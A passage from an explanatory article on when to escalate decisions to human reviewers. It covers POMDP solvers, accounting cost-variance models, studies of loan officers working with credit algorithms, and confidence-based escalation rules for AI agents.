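Straight lines don't guarantee a simple policy, either. In one machine-repair model that Monahan describes, an inspection reveals the machine's exact condition. As the probability of a fault rises, the best action can change from leaving the machine alone to inspecting it, back to leaving it alone, and then to repairing it. In another model, a decision-maker can take an uncertain reward, pay for an imperfect test or wait for the next reward. The best action can change five times as the belief rises: wait, test, wait, test, wait, take the reward. A company that adds tests and future orders to its model should therefore calculate the ranges of belief where each action is best instead of assuming a single band.

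### How solvers handle larger problems

With two hidden states, a company hardly needs specialised software. It can divide the range of b into 1,000 steps, calculate the best action at each step for the last decision, and work backwards through the earlier decisions. Shaikh computes a schedule of cut-offs on a grid in this way. The method becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A grid with steps of one percentage point has 101 points for two states, 5,151 for three, 176,851 for four and about 26 billion for eight.

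Exact solvers avoid the grid by storing the lines. The first practical one was the "one-pass" algorithm that Edward Sondik developed in the 1970s. An exact solver starts with the lines for the last decision. It then combines each action with every choice of follow-up plan for each signal to get the lines for the previous decision. Finally, it removes every line that is not the highest at any belief, such as the line for "escalate at once" in the supplier's table. Monahan gives a linear program, a small optimisation problem, for this check.

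With four actions and two signals, the number of lines grows from 4 for one decision to 64 for two, 16,384 for three and about 1.07 billion for four, before the solver removes any. Monahan warned in 1982 that the number could exceed the storage of any existing computer. Computers are far more powerful now, but this growth still limits exact solvers to models with a few states and signals or a short horizon.

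Point-based solvers still use lines, but compute them for only a sample of beliefs. They simulate the process to collect a few hundred or thousand beliefs that it is likely to reach. At each backward step they keep only the best line for each of these beliefs, so there are never more lines than beliefs. Each line is the value of a real plan, so the solver never overstates what the company can achieve, though it may miss a better plan. Point-based solvers suit models with roughly dozens to thousands of states, such as a detailed model of one customer that includes distress, fraud, disputes and the age of each problem.

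Sampling solvers do their calculations when a decision is due, rather than working out a policy in advance. They draw many possible hidden states from the current belief, simulate actions and signals from each, and average the payoffs. They spend most of the simulations on the actions that look best so far. They need only a program that can simulate the process, not complete tables of probabilities, so they suit models with too many states to list, such as one that links hundreds of customers through shared buyers. But they have to repeat the work for every decision, and their answer varies with the random draws.

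An older shortcut is to base decisions only on recent signals and actions. Loren Platzman, whose algorithm Monahan describes, limited the decision-maker's memory in this way and calculated how far the resulting policy could be from the best one. Many companies already do something similar when they look at a customer's last three payments.

### When accountants investigate a cost overrun

Accountants were among the first to apply this mathematics to business. Many manufacturers set a standard cost for each process and compare it with the actual cost every month. The difference, called a cost variance, may be due to chance, or the process may be out of control, for example because a machine is wasting material. Investigating costs money, which is wasted if nothing is wrong. The condition of the process is the hidden state, and the cost report is the signal.

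The simplest rules ignored these costs. A company might investigate every variance of more than 10%, or every one more than two or three standard deviations from the standard. Gribbin (1989), in *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances*, credits Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke with introducing the costs and benefits of investigation in 1961. In their model, the company investigates if

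C < (1 − p) × L,

where C is the cost of an investigation, L is the saving from correcting a fault and p is the probability that the process is in control. This is the supplier's lower cut-off for a perfect reviewer, with a probability of trouble above C ÷ L. Duvall's *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances*, from 1967, also weighed costs against benefits, but allowed the fault to have any size instead of being simply present or absent.

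Two papers from 1969 modeled the problem as what is now called a POMDP. Thomas Dyckman updated p with every cost report and allowed for the chance that the process had gone wrong since the last one. He still put all future savings into the single figure L. Largay (1978), in *The Investigation of Cost Variances Modeled as a Partially Observable Markov Process*, explains that L is hard to estimate because it depends on how often the fault will recur and how long the correction will last. Robert Kaplan replaced L with a dynamic program, so the value of investigating now takes into account that the company can also investigate next month, when it will have another report.

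According to Largay, research on the subject declined abruptly after 1969 because Kaplan and Dyckman had identified the right model but nobody could solve it for problems of practical size. Largay applied Sondik's algorithm to their model and published a complete program, believed to be the first openly available one. The same mathematics was also used in auditing, where Monahan describes a model of a company's internal controls in which the possible actions are to do nothing, audit or restore the controls.

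These models had disappointing results in tests. In *A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models* (1976), Magee compared seven rules, including a benchmark with perfect knowledge of the process. Gribbin reports that Kaplan's dynamic program was the best of the realistic rules, but only slightly better than investigating every cost more than two standard deviations above the standard. Jacobs tested six models in a field experiment in 1978, and none was consistently the best. Models that used several past reports did somewhat better than those that used only the latest, and Dyckman's and Kaplan's models gave similar results. Jacobs measured physical quantities such as materials used, so the results may not carry over to costs in dollars.

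Dittman and Prakash then proposed a rule that triggers an investigation at a single critical cost, without updating beliefs. In their comparison, this rule saved almost as much as Kaplan's dynamic program. Gribbin argued that it would be the better choice once programming costs were included. That argument is much weaker now that a two-state dynamic program takes a few lines of code.

Magee's *Cost Control with Imperfect Parameter Knowledge* notes that managers seldom know the quantities these models require, such as the average cost when a process is out of control. Most of the models also assume that costs follow a normal distribution. When Gribbin examined labour-cost variances, as percentages of standard cost, from 14 departments of a manufacturing plant, two statistical tests rejected this assumption for 12 of the departments. Magee's simulation paper suggests that managers' incentives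 are another reason companies didn't adopt the complex models. A manager whose bonus depends on meeting the budget may not want the policy with the lowest long-run cost.

Later work divided the investigation into stages. The thesis *An evaluation of alternative cost variance investigation models* added a partial investigation to the usual choice between a full one and none. *The value of multiple testing in cost variance investigation* (1993) found that the best investigation generally consists of more than one test. The supplier's bank report followed by a review is also an investigation in stages.

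### Escalating partway through a task

Shaikh's August 2026 paper on language models compares planning ahead with looking only one step ahead. In its setup, a small model can hand its task to a larger, stronger one at any point, so escalation here does not involve a human. The belief is the probability that the small model's finished answer will be correct, and each piece of text the model generates provides a new signal.

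Shaikh's proof that the best policy has a single cut-off at each step compares the cost of handing over with the cost of continuing. The cost of handing over is constant, because Shaikh assumes that the larger model is equally likely to succeed on every task. The cost of continuing falls as the belief rises, because a model that is doing well now will probably still be doing well after the next signal, so the two costs can cross only once. The proof requires the signals to be independent once the outcome is known. The supplier needs a band with two cut-offs because its third option, declining, is best at high values of b.

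In the simulation, the small model succeeds on 60% of tasks and the larger one on 90%. An answer takes 40 steps, each costing 0.002. A handover costs 0.15 and a wrong answer costs 1. At each step the policy receives a random number that tends to be lower if the answer will be correct. Shaikh ran the policies on 40,000 simulated tasks. The cost column below includes computing and handovers but not wrong answers.

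| Policy | Correct answers | Cost per task | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Larger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Hand over after any single bad signal (tuned) | 91.0% | 0.114 | not reported |
| One-step rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Finish the answer, then decide (tuned) | 95.9% | 0.140 | not reported |
| One constant cut-off on the belief (tuned) | 95.8% | 0.111 | not reported |
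| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The one-step rule compares handing over now with finishing the whole answer alone, and leaves out the option of continuing for one more step and handing over then. At the first step its cut-off is 82.8%, well above the starting belief of 60%, so it hands over 62% of tasks after a single signal. The optimal policy, which Shaikh calculates by dynamic programming, keeps its cut-off between 2% and 8% for almost the whole answer, because waiting adds 0.002 to the total loss and may reduce it by 0.15. At the last step, when no more evidence can arrive, the cut-off jumps to 75%.

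This pattern depends on the penalty for waiting. When Shaikh raised it to 0.02 per step, the optimal cut-off was close to 100% for the first 20 steps, fell to about 20% near step 37 and rose again to about 30% by step 39.

The 96.0% isn't evidence that the pair of models can outperform the larger one. It exceeds 90.1% because the small model keeps the tasks it is almost certain to get right, while the larger model's success rate doesn't fall on the harder tasks it receives. Shaikh advises readers to give this comparison no weight. The single constant cut-off, at 95.8%, did almost as well as the full dynamic program, much as the two-standard-deviation rule did in Magee's simulation. But Shaikh had to tune this cut-off on the simulated tasks, whereas the dynamic program calculated its own from the costs and probabilities.

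Shaikh then tried the approach on real models, using a small and a larger version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models for writing code. The test set had 257 short programming tasks with automatic checks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. The larger model solved only 54 of the small model's 97 failures, so no handover policy could have exceeded 83.3%. This confirms that assuming a constant success rate is unrealistic, because tasks the small model fails are also harder for the larger one.

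With a cut-off of 50%, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Together, the two models reached 74.7% accuracy and generated about as much text as the small model alone. Letting the small model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over the task gave about the same accuracy but generated 41% more text than the small model alone. The comparison counts text from both models equally, although the larger model's text costs more to produce.

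This test used only a constant cut-off, so it doesn't show whether the dynamic program helps with real models. It covers one pair of models, one set of tasks and one run. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its results depend on how well calibrated the belief is. For a supplier, its most useful lesson is that the one-step rule, which treats every decision as the last, escalates too early when further evidence is cheap and quick to gather.

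Failed attempts can also serve as evidence. *OR for AI That Does OR* (Bu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) studies language models that translate business problems into mathematical ones for planning software. The hidden state is the problem's difficulty, and each failure makes it more likely that the problem is difficult. The system then tries again, calls a more expensive model or stops. For a simplified version of the problem, the paper gives conditions under which moving from cheaper models to more expensive ones is best. On five test problems, two small models that solved 29% and 48% of them in single attempts reached 95% to 100% accuracy within this system. A simulator can check each of the system's attempts immediately, whereas a supplier may not learn for months that a credit decision was bad.

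### Deciding when enough cases have been reviewed

A company may also need to answer a question about its orders as a group, such as whether too many distressed customers are getting automatic approval. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to answer such questions at the lowest cost. Each item has a hidden yes-or-no label, which an AI system can estimate cheaply and a human can determine at a higher cost. The aim is to decide which of two values is the true share of "yes" labels, while keeping the risk of each possible error below a chosen limit.

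The method builds on Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from 1945. Suppose the supplier wants to know whether 1% or 3% of its automatically approved orders come from distressed customers, and accepts a 5% risk of either mistake. It reviews the orders one at a time and tracks how likely the results would be if the share were 3%, divided by how likely they would be if it were 1%. Each distressed customer multiplies this ratio by 3, and each sound one multiplies it by about 0.98. The supplier stops when the ratio reaches 19, which supports 3%, or falls to 1/19, which supports 1%. It could conclude 3% after finding three distressed customers among the first 20, or 1% after finding 145 sound customers in a row.

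Ham and colleagues add the choice of how to examine each item. Their policy, SCALE, can use the AI alone, go directly to a human, or ask the AI first and escalate to a human depending on its answer. A human label is more useful after an ambiguous AI answer than after a clear one, because it adds more information to what the AI has provided. Its usefulness also depends on the results so far, so the same AI answer may justify a review early in the test but not near the end. The company must choose the number of items in advance, and SCALE includes a fallback test in case the items run out before the ratio reaches either limit.

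They also calculate a minimum cost for any valid test and prove that SCALE comes close to it as the permitted error rates approach zero. In their numerical example, SCALE cost up to 36.37% less than the cheaper of using only humans or only AI as the price of human review varied. The saving was largest at intermediate prices. When humans were cheap, SCALE used them for almost everything, and when they were very expensive, it relied on the AI. The saving reached 39.16% when they made the error limits stricter. A company that doesn't know how often the AI is wrong first has to have both the AI and a human label a pilot sample.

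The model assumes that the human's label is correct. The supplier can't assume this, because its reviewer refuses only 80% of distressed customers and also refuses 10% of sound ones. The reviewer would refuse 10.7% of orders if 1% came from distressed customers, and 12.1% if 3% did. These rates are so close that telling the two cases apart would take, on average, about ten times as many reviews as with a reviewer who is always right.

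## How much a human reviewer improves the decision

The review band depends on the reviewer's error rates. The example assumes a reviewer who approves 20% of distressed customers and refuses 10% of sound ones, which puts the band between 2.4% and 30.6%. If the reviewer instead approves half of the distressed customers, the band shrinks to between 3.8% and 15.3%. A customer with a 22.6% probability of distress after one late payment then falls outside it. Escalating that customer's order would lose 790 on average instead of earning 430, so the supplier should refuse it without a review.

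A company can easily get these rates wrong by including cases the system would not escalate. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 old files of distressed customers. In 60 of them the customer had missed several payments, and the reviewer refuses all 60. The other 40 are borderline, and the reviewer wrongly approves 20 of them. The overall error rate is 20%, but the system refuses the obvious cases by itself and escalates only the borderline ones, where the reviewer's error rate is 50%.

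Even on the right cases, the supplier needs many reviews to measure the rates well. At b = 22.6%, a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer approves fewer than about 31% of distressed customers. If 30 escalated customers are distressed and the reviewer approves 6 of them, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 39%. If one in ten escalated customers is distressed, finding 30 takes about 300 reviews. To count wrong refusals, the supplier can approve a small random sample of the refused orders, as with automatic refusals.

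### Evidence from lending

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes the experiment closest to the supplier's problem. It involved 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit. The same machine-learning model gave all of them a credit score and a recommended credit line for each customer. A randomly chosen half also got a slider to move the credit line up or down to reflect their own knowledge. Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell 13% more at the companies with the slider.

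This improvement came from private customers without social media accounts, about which the model probably had the least information. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or private ones with social media accounts. Payment got worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. The companies with the slider may have accepted this risk to win sales, since their total orders grew much faster than those of the companies without it.

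The experiment shows that people can improve on a credit model, but it doesn't measure a reviewer's error rates. Companies without the slider could often depart from the recommendations too, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The main measure counted any overdue payment, which is a much milder problem than losing the 18,000. Costello and colleagues did find that fewer debts went to collection agencies, again mainly among the private customers without social media accounts.

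In car lending, an automated system did better than people. One of the ten largest American car lenders randomly sent each application to either the system or a human underwriter. Using about 2 million applications and the 140,000 resulting loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the system's results stayed fairly stable. This weakens the case for escalation, because a company would normally escalate the difficult loans.

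Some of the difference was due to incentives. The lender charged more for loans above 125% of the car's value and required an exception to approve them. Underwriters who wanted to win a dealer's business therefore had a reason to offer risky borrowers a loan just below this limit. Among loans just below the limit, the system's default rate after three years was 8 percentage points (38%) lower than the underwriters'. A supplier whose reviewers earn a bonus on sales could have the same problem.

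Jansen and colleagues tested people working instead of the system, but a reviewer in an escalation process works after the system and can use its results. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied such a process at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. For loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the loan amount. The median change was a gain of 0.02%, and 52% of the changes increased profit, but a few large losses pulled the average down.

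The officers improved decisions more when they used information the AI model lacked, such as a borrower's relationships with suppliers or a relative's promise to help with payments. They improved decisions less when they knew the borrower personally, had fallen behind their colleagues in approvals, or were handling a complicated application. Halfway through the year, the company began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, private information helped more and most of the incentive problems did less harm, but complexity and fatigue did more harm.

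These profit figures are weak evidence of whether the officers were right to approve the loans. The AI model had recommended refusing 61% of them. Chen and colleagues calculated the model's profit on these loans as if the company had lent on the model's suggested terms, so they did not credit the model with avoiding losses by refusing. The sample also leaves out every loan the officers refused. The study is therefore less useful for estimating the officers' total value than for showing when they do better or worse.

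Liu studied more than 30,000 loans from another Chinese small-business lender. According to Chen and colleagues, Liu found that a machine-learning model outperformed the loan officers, partly because the officers used less financial information and gave too much weight to the most noticeable parts of it.

The best evidence in favour of human underwriters comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, examined 179,968 car loans that Nissan and Volkswagen's American finance companies made between 2018 and 2022. At certain credit scores, the share of automated decisions jumped, so similar borrowers on either side of those scores had different chances of getting a human underwriter. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. After the pandemic began, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year,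 9.1 points within two and 14.3 points within three. Human underwriters had responded to the crisis with smaller loans and shorter terms.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Only 2.7% of the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing one of the credit-score limits raised the chance of an automated decision by only about 8 percentage points, so the method magnifies small differences in default rates, and any errors in them, more than tenfold. But Khoei also compared whole lenders and found that fully automated ones did worse during the pandemic than those that used both automated and human decisions.

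These studies suggest that the supplier's reviewers are most useful when they can learn something the system doesn't know. That is more likely for a new customer with little history than for one with five years of invoices, even if both have the same b, so the two groups can have separate review bands, like the builders and retailers earlier. If a sudden recession causes many more than 2% of sound customers to become distressed each month, b will be too low for almost everyone, and many of the affected orders will never reach a reviewer. A manager has to notice the change and raise the 2% estimate.

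### Reviewers who copy the recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation without checking it properly. Suppose the supplier's system recommends approval when b is below 10% and refusal when b is above it. The reviewer copies this recommendation half the time, and otherwise judges the order with the usual error rates. The effect depends on what the system recommends:

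| b | Recommendation | Distressed customers approved | Sound customers refused | Value of review | Value without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Approve | 60% | 5% | 1,115 | 1,000 |
| 22.6% | Decline | 10% | 55% | 140 | 0 |

If the reviewer never copied the recommendation, the two reviews would be worth 1,380 and 430. A review stops being worthwhile if the reviewer copies the recommendation more than 72% of the time at b = 5%, or more than 74% at b = 22.6%.

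Copying is hard to detect from how often reviewers agree with the system. At b = 5%, a reviewer who never copies would approve 86.5% of orders, and one who copies half the time would approve about 93%. A better test is to give reviewers old files in which the recommendation turned out to be wrong and count how many of the errors they catch.

Reviewers can also disagree too much. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment with loan officers who used a highly accurate algorithm. Following it was usually right. The officers improved the results by correcting a fairly small number of its mistakes, but made decisions worse when they disagreed with it too much. They were most successful when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. The best collaboration mainly reduced wrongful refusals, without a significant increase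 in risky approvals.

The other lending studies also provide more evidence of people departing from recommendations than copying them. Costello and colleagues found that the amount of credit differed from the model's recommendation by 62% on average, even before the slider. The Chinese loan officers often overruled refusals, but their company had brought them in because the AI model was rejecting too many applicants. These findings may not apply to reviewers who check hundreds of fraud alerts or insurance claims a day, since they have less time for each case and may not be able to talk to the customer.

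### What to show the reviewer

A company can show its reviewers the system's exact belief, the signals behind it, a simple recommendation, or nothing from the system. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) compared some of these options in an experiment with 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors. The participants read simplified versions of real loan applications and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no help from AI. Another saw an AI model's risk score, and three more saw only whether the score was above or below a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

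The 50% cut-off worked best. Participants who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than the full-score group.

People can decide better with less information because many of them don't give a score the right weight. A loan officer may refuse a loan even when the score narrowly justifies approval. If the display says only that the score is above the cut-off, this case looks the same as the clearer ones, so the officer would approve it too.

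Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single cut-off is roughly where someone relying only on the AI model would switch from refusing to approving. In the experiment, this was 50%, because both kinds of mistake cost the same. For the supplier, it would be 10%, because approving a distressed customer costs nine times as much as refusing a sound one.

But the participants knew nothing useful about the loans beyond what was already in the AI model's score. The 4-point gain closed only 40% of the gap between the group with the full score and a perfectly rational decision-maker. This implies that a program applying the 50% cut-off would have been about 6 points more accurate than the best group of people. If the supplier's reviewers also had nothing to add, the supplier should not escalate to them unless the law requires a person to decide.

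Reviewers who do have their own information need to see the value of b, not just whether it is above 10%. Suppose the reviewer calls a customer and hears reassuring news that is three times as common among sound customers as among distressed ones. If b was 15%, it falls to 5.6%, and the supplier should approve. If b was 30%, it falls only to 12.5%, and the supplier should decline. A reviewer whose display shows only "above 10%" can't tell which case applies.

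Showing the reasons for a recommendation can also help. In Lu's experiment, officers who could see the algorithm's main factors chose better cases in which to disagree with it, though they did not disagree much more often. For the supplier, the display could list the latest signals and how much each one raised or lowered b. The reviewer could then see, for example, that b rose because of a late payment that was really a dispute over damaged goods.

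Reviewers who see nothing from the system can't copy it, so their verdicts are more independent. According to Khoei, credit analysts at some American car lenders judge referred applications without full access to the factors that the automated system used. But analysts may then repeat work the system has already done, and probably do it worse. A compromise is to ask reviewers for a provisional verdict, then show them b and its signals and let them change their minds. Each review will take longer, but if the supplier records both verdicts, it can measure how often seeing b improves the decision.

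### Using the verdict as a signal

A reviewer's verdict can be wrong, so the system should use it to update b, as it does with a late payment. For the invented reviewer, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 80% ÷ 10%, or 8, and an approval has a ratio of 20% ÷ 90%, or 0.22. The table shows how b changes from 22.6% after a verdict from this reviewer or either of two others.

| Reviewer | b after approval | b after refusal |
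|---|---|---|
| Approves 20% of distressed customers | 6.1% | 70.0% |
| Approves 50% of distressed customers | 14.0% | 59.3% |
| Approves 20%, but copies a recommendation to refuse half the time | 6.1% | 32.3% |

The second row shows why a weak reviewer isn't worth consulting about this customer. Even after the reviewer approves the order, b is above 10%, so shipping the goods would still lose money on average.

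The last row shows that agreement provides little information when the reviewer tends to copy the system. An approval is as informative as before, because this reviewer approves only after judging the case independently. The supplier should therefore record the system's recommendation with each verdict.

Treating the reviewer's verdicts as certain would cause mistakes the following month. If the system set b to zero after an approval, the prediction step would raise it to only 2.0% a month later, and the next order would go through automatically. If the system instead set b to the correct 6.1%, it would rise to 7.4%, which is high enough for another review.

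The likelihood ratios must come from customers whose signals are similar to those of the customer under review. Among customers with the same payment record, a reviewer who looks only at late payments would refuse distressed and sound ones equally often. The verdict would then have a ratio of 1 and leave b unchanged, even though the reviewer may seem accurate across all customers. For the same reason, a second review based on the same notes adds little.

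### Reliability and workload as hidden states

So far, the reviewer's error rates have been known and constant. In practice, a supplier may be unsure how good a new reviewer is, and an experienced one can become careless. A POMDP can include the reviewer's reliability as another hidden state, with its own belief.

Suppose the supplier thinks there is an 80% chance that a new reviewer is careful and approves 20% of distressed customers, and a 20% chance that the reviewer is careless and approves 50%. The supplier then expects the reviewer to approve 26% of distressed customers, so it should still escalate at b = 22.6%. Then a customer whom the reviewer approved turns out to have been distressed. The probability that the reviewer is careless rises to 38%, and the expected error rate to about 32%. This is just above the 31% limit, so the supplier should now refuse such customers automatically.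 A review would lose only about 40 on average, but several more mistakes would narrow the whole band.

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) tested this idea in simulated games in *Learning to Trust*. In one, an agent chases a moving target and can ask an adviser where to go, but loses time by asking. The adviser's reliability is hidden and ranges from random to nearly perfect. When the advice was random, an agent that assumed the adviser was reliable asked about 22 times per round. An agent that learned the adviser's reliability asked only 0.33 times per round and scored much better, though slightly worse than an agent that never asked. With a nearly perfect adviser, the learning agent did as well as one that trusted the adviser from the start.

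A reviewer's reliability can also change. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested another version of the agent, which assumed a 5% chance at each step that the adviser's reliability had changed. This version adapted faster when the advice got worse, but it also kept checking whether a useless adviser had improved, asking for advice 5.75 times per round. A supplier that expects a reviewer's reliability to change often would likewise pay for more reviews by a poor reviewer.

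In a second game, where each question carried a direct penalty, the learning agents never asked. They missed good advice because they started with too little confidence in the adviser to accept the penalty for a first question. The supplier could make the same mistake if a few bad decisions led it to stop escalating. Without new verdicts, it would not find out that the reviewer had improved. To avoid this, it can keep sending the reviewer a few orders, or old files with known outcomes.

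Workload can also be a hidden state. Gupta and Srivastava (2023), in *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, asked 100 people to look for mines in underwater videos and, at the same time, press a key whenever a green light turned red. Slow reactions to the light, missed mines and false alarms signalled high workload. The researchers used a hidden Markov model to estimate how workload changed, and a POMDP to choose between normal and slower playback. People with a high workload found fewer mines at normal speed, but workload made little difference at the slower speed.

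When the POMDP chose the speed, participants' scores were 26.5% higher than when they chose it themselves. When some videos could also go to an automated detector, the improvement was 50.3%. The scores included a penalty for videos waiting in the queue, so these figures do not measure accuracy alone. The task was also very different from a credit review, because each video lasted only 5 to 15 seconds and the system received new workload signals after every one.

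A supplier would have weaker signals of workload, such as the time spent on each file or the number of reviews since the last break, and estimating workload from them may not be worth the effort. At the Chinese lender, officers added slightly less profit during the busiest hours and just before dinner. Complicated applications reduced the profit they added by two to six times as much. The supplier can probably gain more by giving complicated cases to reviewers who know the customer's industry than by estimating who is tired.

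## Escalation rate against decision quality when reviewers are scarce

The review band is based on the assumption that reviewers have time for every order in it. When they don't, the supplier has to decide which of those orders to review and whether hiring more reviewers would be worth the cost. In an invented example, a batch of 1,000 orders contains only four levels of belief, and the reviewer again approves 20% of distressed customers and refuses 10% of sound ones. The gain from a review is its value minus the value of the best automatic action.

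| b | Orders | Best automatic action | Value without review | Value with review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | Approve | 1,800 | 1,596 | −204 |
| 5% | 120 | Approve | 1,000 | 1,380 | 380 |
| 15% | 50 | Decline | 0 | 840 | 840 |
| 50% | 30 | Decline | 0 | −1,050 | −1,050 |

At 5%, reviews help by stopping orders from distressed customers. Among 100 orders, five come from such customers, and the reviewer stops four of them, which saves 72,000. The reviewer also refuses sound orders worth 19,000, and fees come to 15,000, so the gain is 38,000, or 380 per review. At 15%, without reviews, the supplier would refuse every order, so reviews help by letting sound orders through. Among 100 orders, the reviewer approves sound ones worth 153,000 and distressed ones that lose 54,000. After fees of 15,000, the gain is 84,000, or 840 per review.

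| Orders reviewed | Escalation rate per order | Value of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,560,000 |
| The 50 at 15% | 5% | 1,602,000 |
| The 50 at 15% and the 120 at 5% | 17% | 1,647,600 |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 1,452,900 |

Decision quality therefore rises quickly with the escalation rate, then more slowly, then falls. Reviewing every order leaves the business 107,100 worse off than reviewing none. Most of the damage comes from the 800 orders at 1%. The reviewer would catch about six distressed customers among them, saving 115,200, but would also refuse about 79 sound ones, losing 158,400, and charge 120,000 in fees.

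### Ranking by gain and the shadow price

If the reviewer has time for only 50 orders, the supplier does better to have 50 orders at 15% reviewed than to start with the riskiest. Starting with the riskiest would mean reviewing all 30 orders at 50% and 20 of those at 15%, and the batch would be worth 1,545,300. That is 56,700 less than with 50 reviews of orders at 15%, and 14,700 less than with no reviews at all. Ranking by entropy would choose the same 50 orders as ranking by risk.

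The supplier should rank orders by gain instead. For an ordinary order, the gain is

14,600b − 350 if b is below 10%, and 1,650 − 5,400b if b is above 10%.

The gain from a review still peaks at 1,110 when b = 10%. A review is worth almost as much at 8% as at 15%, so ranking orders by gain mixes those the system would approve with those it would decline.

The shadow price is the value of one more review when review capacity is exhausted. With fewer than 50 reviews available, it is 840, because the next review would go to an order at 15%. With between 50 and 170, it is 380. Above 170 it is zero, because no order worth reviewing is left. These figures are net of the usual fee of 150, so with capacity for 100 reviews, the supplier could pay up to 530 in total for an extra one, such as in overtime.

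A shortage of reviewers moves the cut-offs the same way a higher fee does. The supplier adds the shadow price to c in the formulas for the review band, which narrows the band from both ends.

| Shadow price | Review band |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% to 30.6% |
| 380 | 5.0% to 23.5% |
| 840 | 8.2% to 15.0% |
| 1,110 or more | None |

A company can apply this rule to orders as they arrive, without sorting a whole batch. It can set the cut-offs from last month's orders by raising the shadow price until the number of orders inside the band matches the number of available reviews.

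The gain from review also depends on the order's size. If an order at 5% is ten times the usual size, reviewing it gains 5,150, so reviewers should take it before any order of the usual size.

When reviews take different amounts of time, the supplier should rank orders by gain per hour of the reviewer's time. Suppose an order at 15% takes an hour to review because the reviewer has to call the customer's bank, an order at 5% takes 20 minutes, and each review costs 150. Orders at 5% should now go first, because reviewing them gains 1,140 per hour, compared with 840 for orders at 15%.

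The best escalation rate depends on the mix of orders as well as on the reviewer. If a recession raised the risk on 300 of the 800 safest orders from 1% to 5%, the number of worthwhile reviews would rise from 170 to 470, and the best rate from 17% to 47%. A supplier that still escalated 17% would miss 300 reviews worth 380 each, or 114,000 in total. Copying another company's escalation rate is also risky, because its customers, margins and reviewers are probably different.

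### Setting a reliability target

Many companies would rather set a target for correct decisions than put a price on each error. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method from the company Scale AI for finding the cheapest escalation rule that meets such a target. When an AI agent finishes a task, the rule either accepts the result or sends it to a human, depending on a signal such as the agent's stated confidence. The reliability of the combined system is

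R = (1 − e) × a + e × h,

where e is the share of cases that go to a human, a is the share of automatically accepted cases that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. Raising e sends more doubtful cases to humans, so a normally rises too.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 750 audits of patient records. In one type, the agent has to establish whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half of the cases to choose a confidence cut-off for each of 16 AI systems and the other half to test it. On the first half, Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5% of cases right on its own and GPT-5.4 got 72.8%, but to meet a target of 76%, Sonnet 5 needed human review of 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula implies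 that about 84% of the answers it gave without human review were correct, against about 78% for GPT-5.4.

The 90% value of h in this test is an assumption, because no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still meet the target, which was 67.7% with Sonnet 5's cut-off and 80.5% with GPT-5.4's. The assumption also means that no escalation rule can make a combined system more than 90% accurate if its automatic decisions are less accurate than its reviewers. When the target reached 85%, every system had to send over 90% of cases to a human.

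The method also requires evidence that the target will hold for new cases. GLM-5.2 had the lowest review rate, 10.9%, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target. It still failed because the lower end of the confidence interval, 72.5%, was below the target. To avoid such failures, Chatrath and colleagues chose cut-offs whose reliability on the first half of the cases exceeded the target by five percentage points. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the rules then passed, compared with 46% without this margin.

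A signal with only a few levels can force a company to review more cases than it needs to. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and none gave a suitable cut-off, so all of its cases went to a human. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen was better at ranking its own answers. But 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest available cut-off was much stricter than necessary. A supplier whose scorecard has only a few risk bands would have the same problem. A belief that can take any value between 0 and 1 allows much finer control over the cut-off.

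A reliability target's main weakness for the supplier is that it counts both kinds of error equally. Without reviews, the system handles 92.9% of the batch correctly. The most valuable plan, with 170 reviews, raises this to 95.9%. If management demanded 97%, the plan with the fewest reviews would cover the 50 orders at 15% and 14 of the orders at 50%. The batch would then be worth 1,587,300, which is 60,300 less than under the most valuable plan. Reviews at 50% make more decisions correct but still lose money, because the reviewer's mistakes, though rarer, cost more. Chatrath and colleagues allow companies to add a limit on severe losses, but a supplier that already knows its costs can maximise value directly.

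### Steps and cases in a purchasing process

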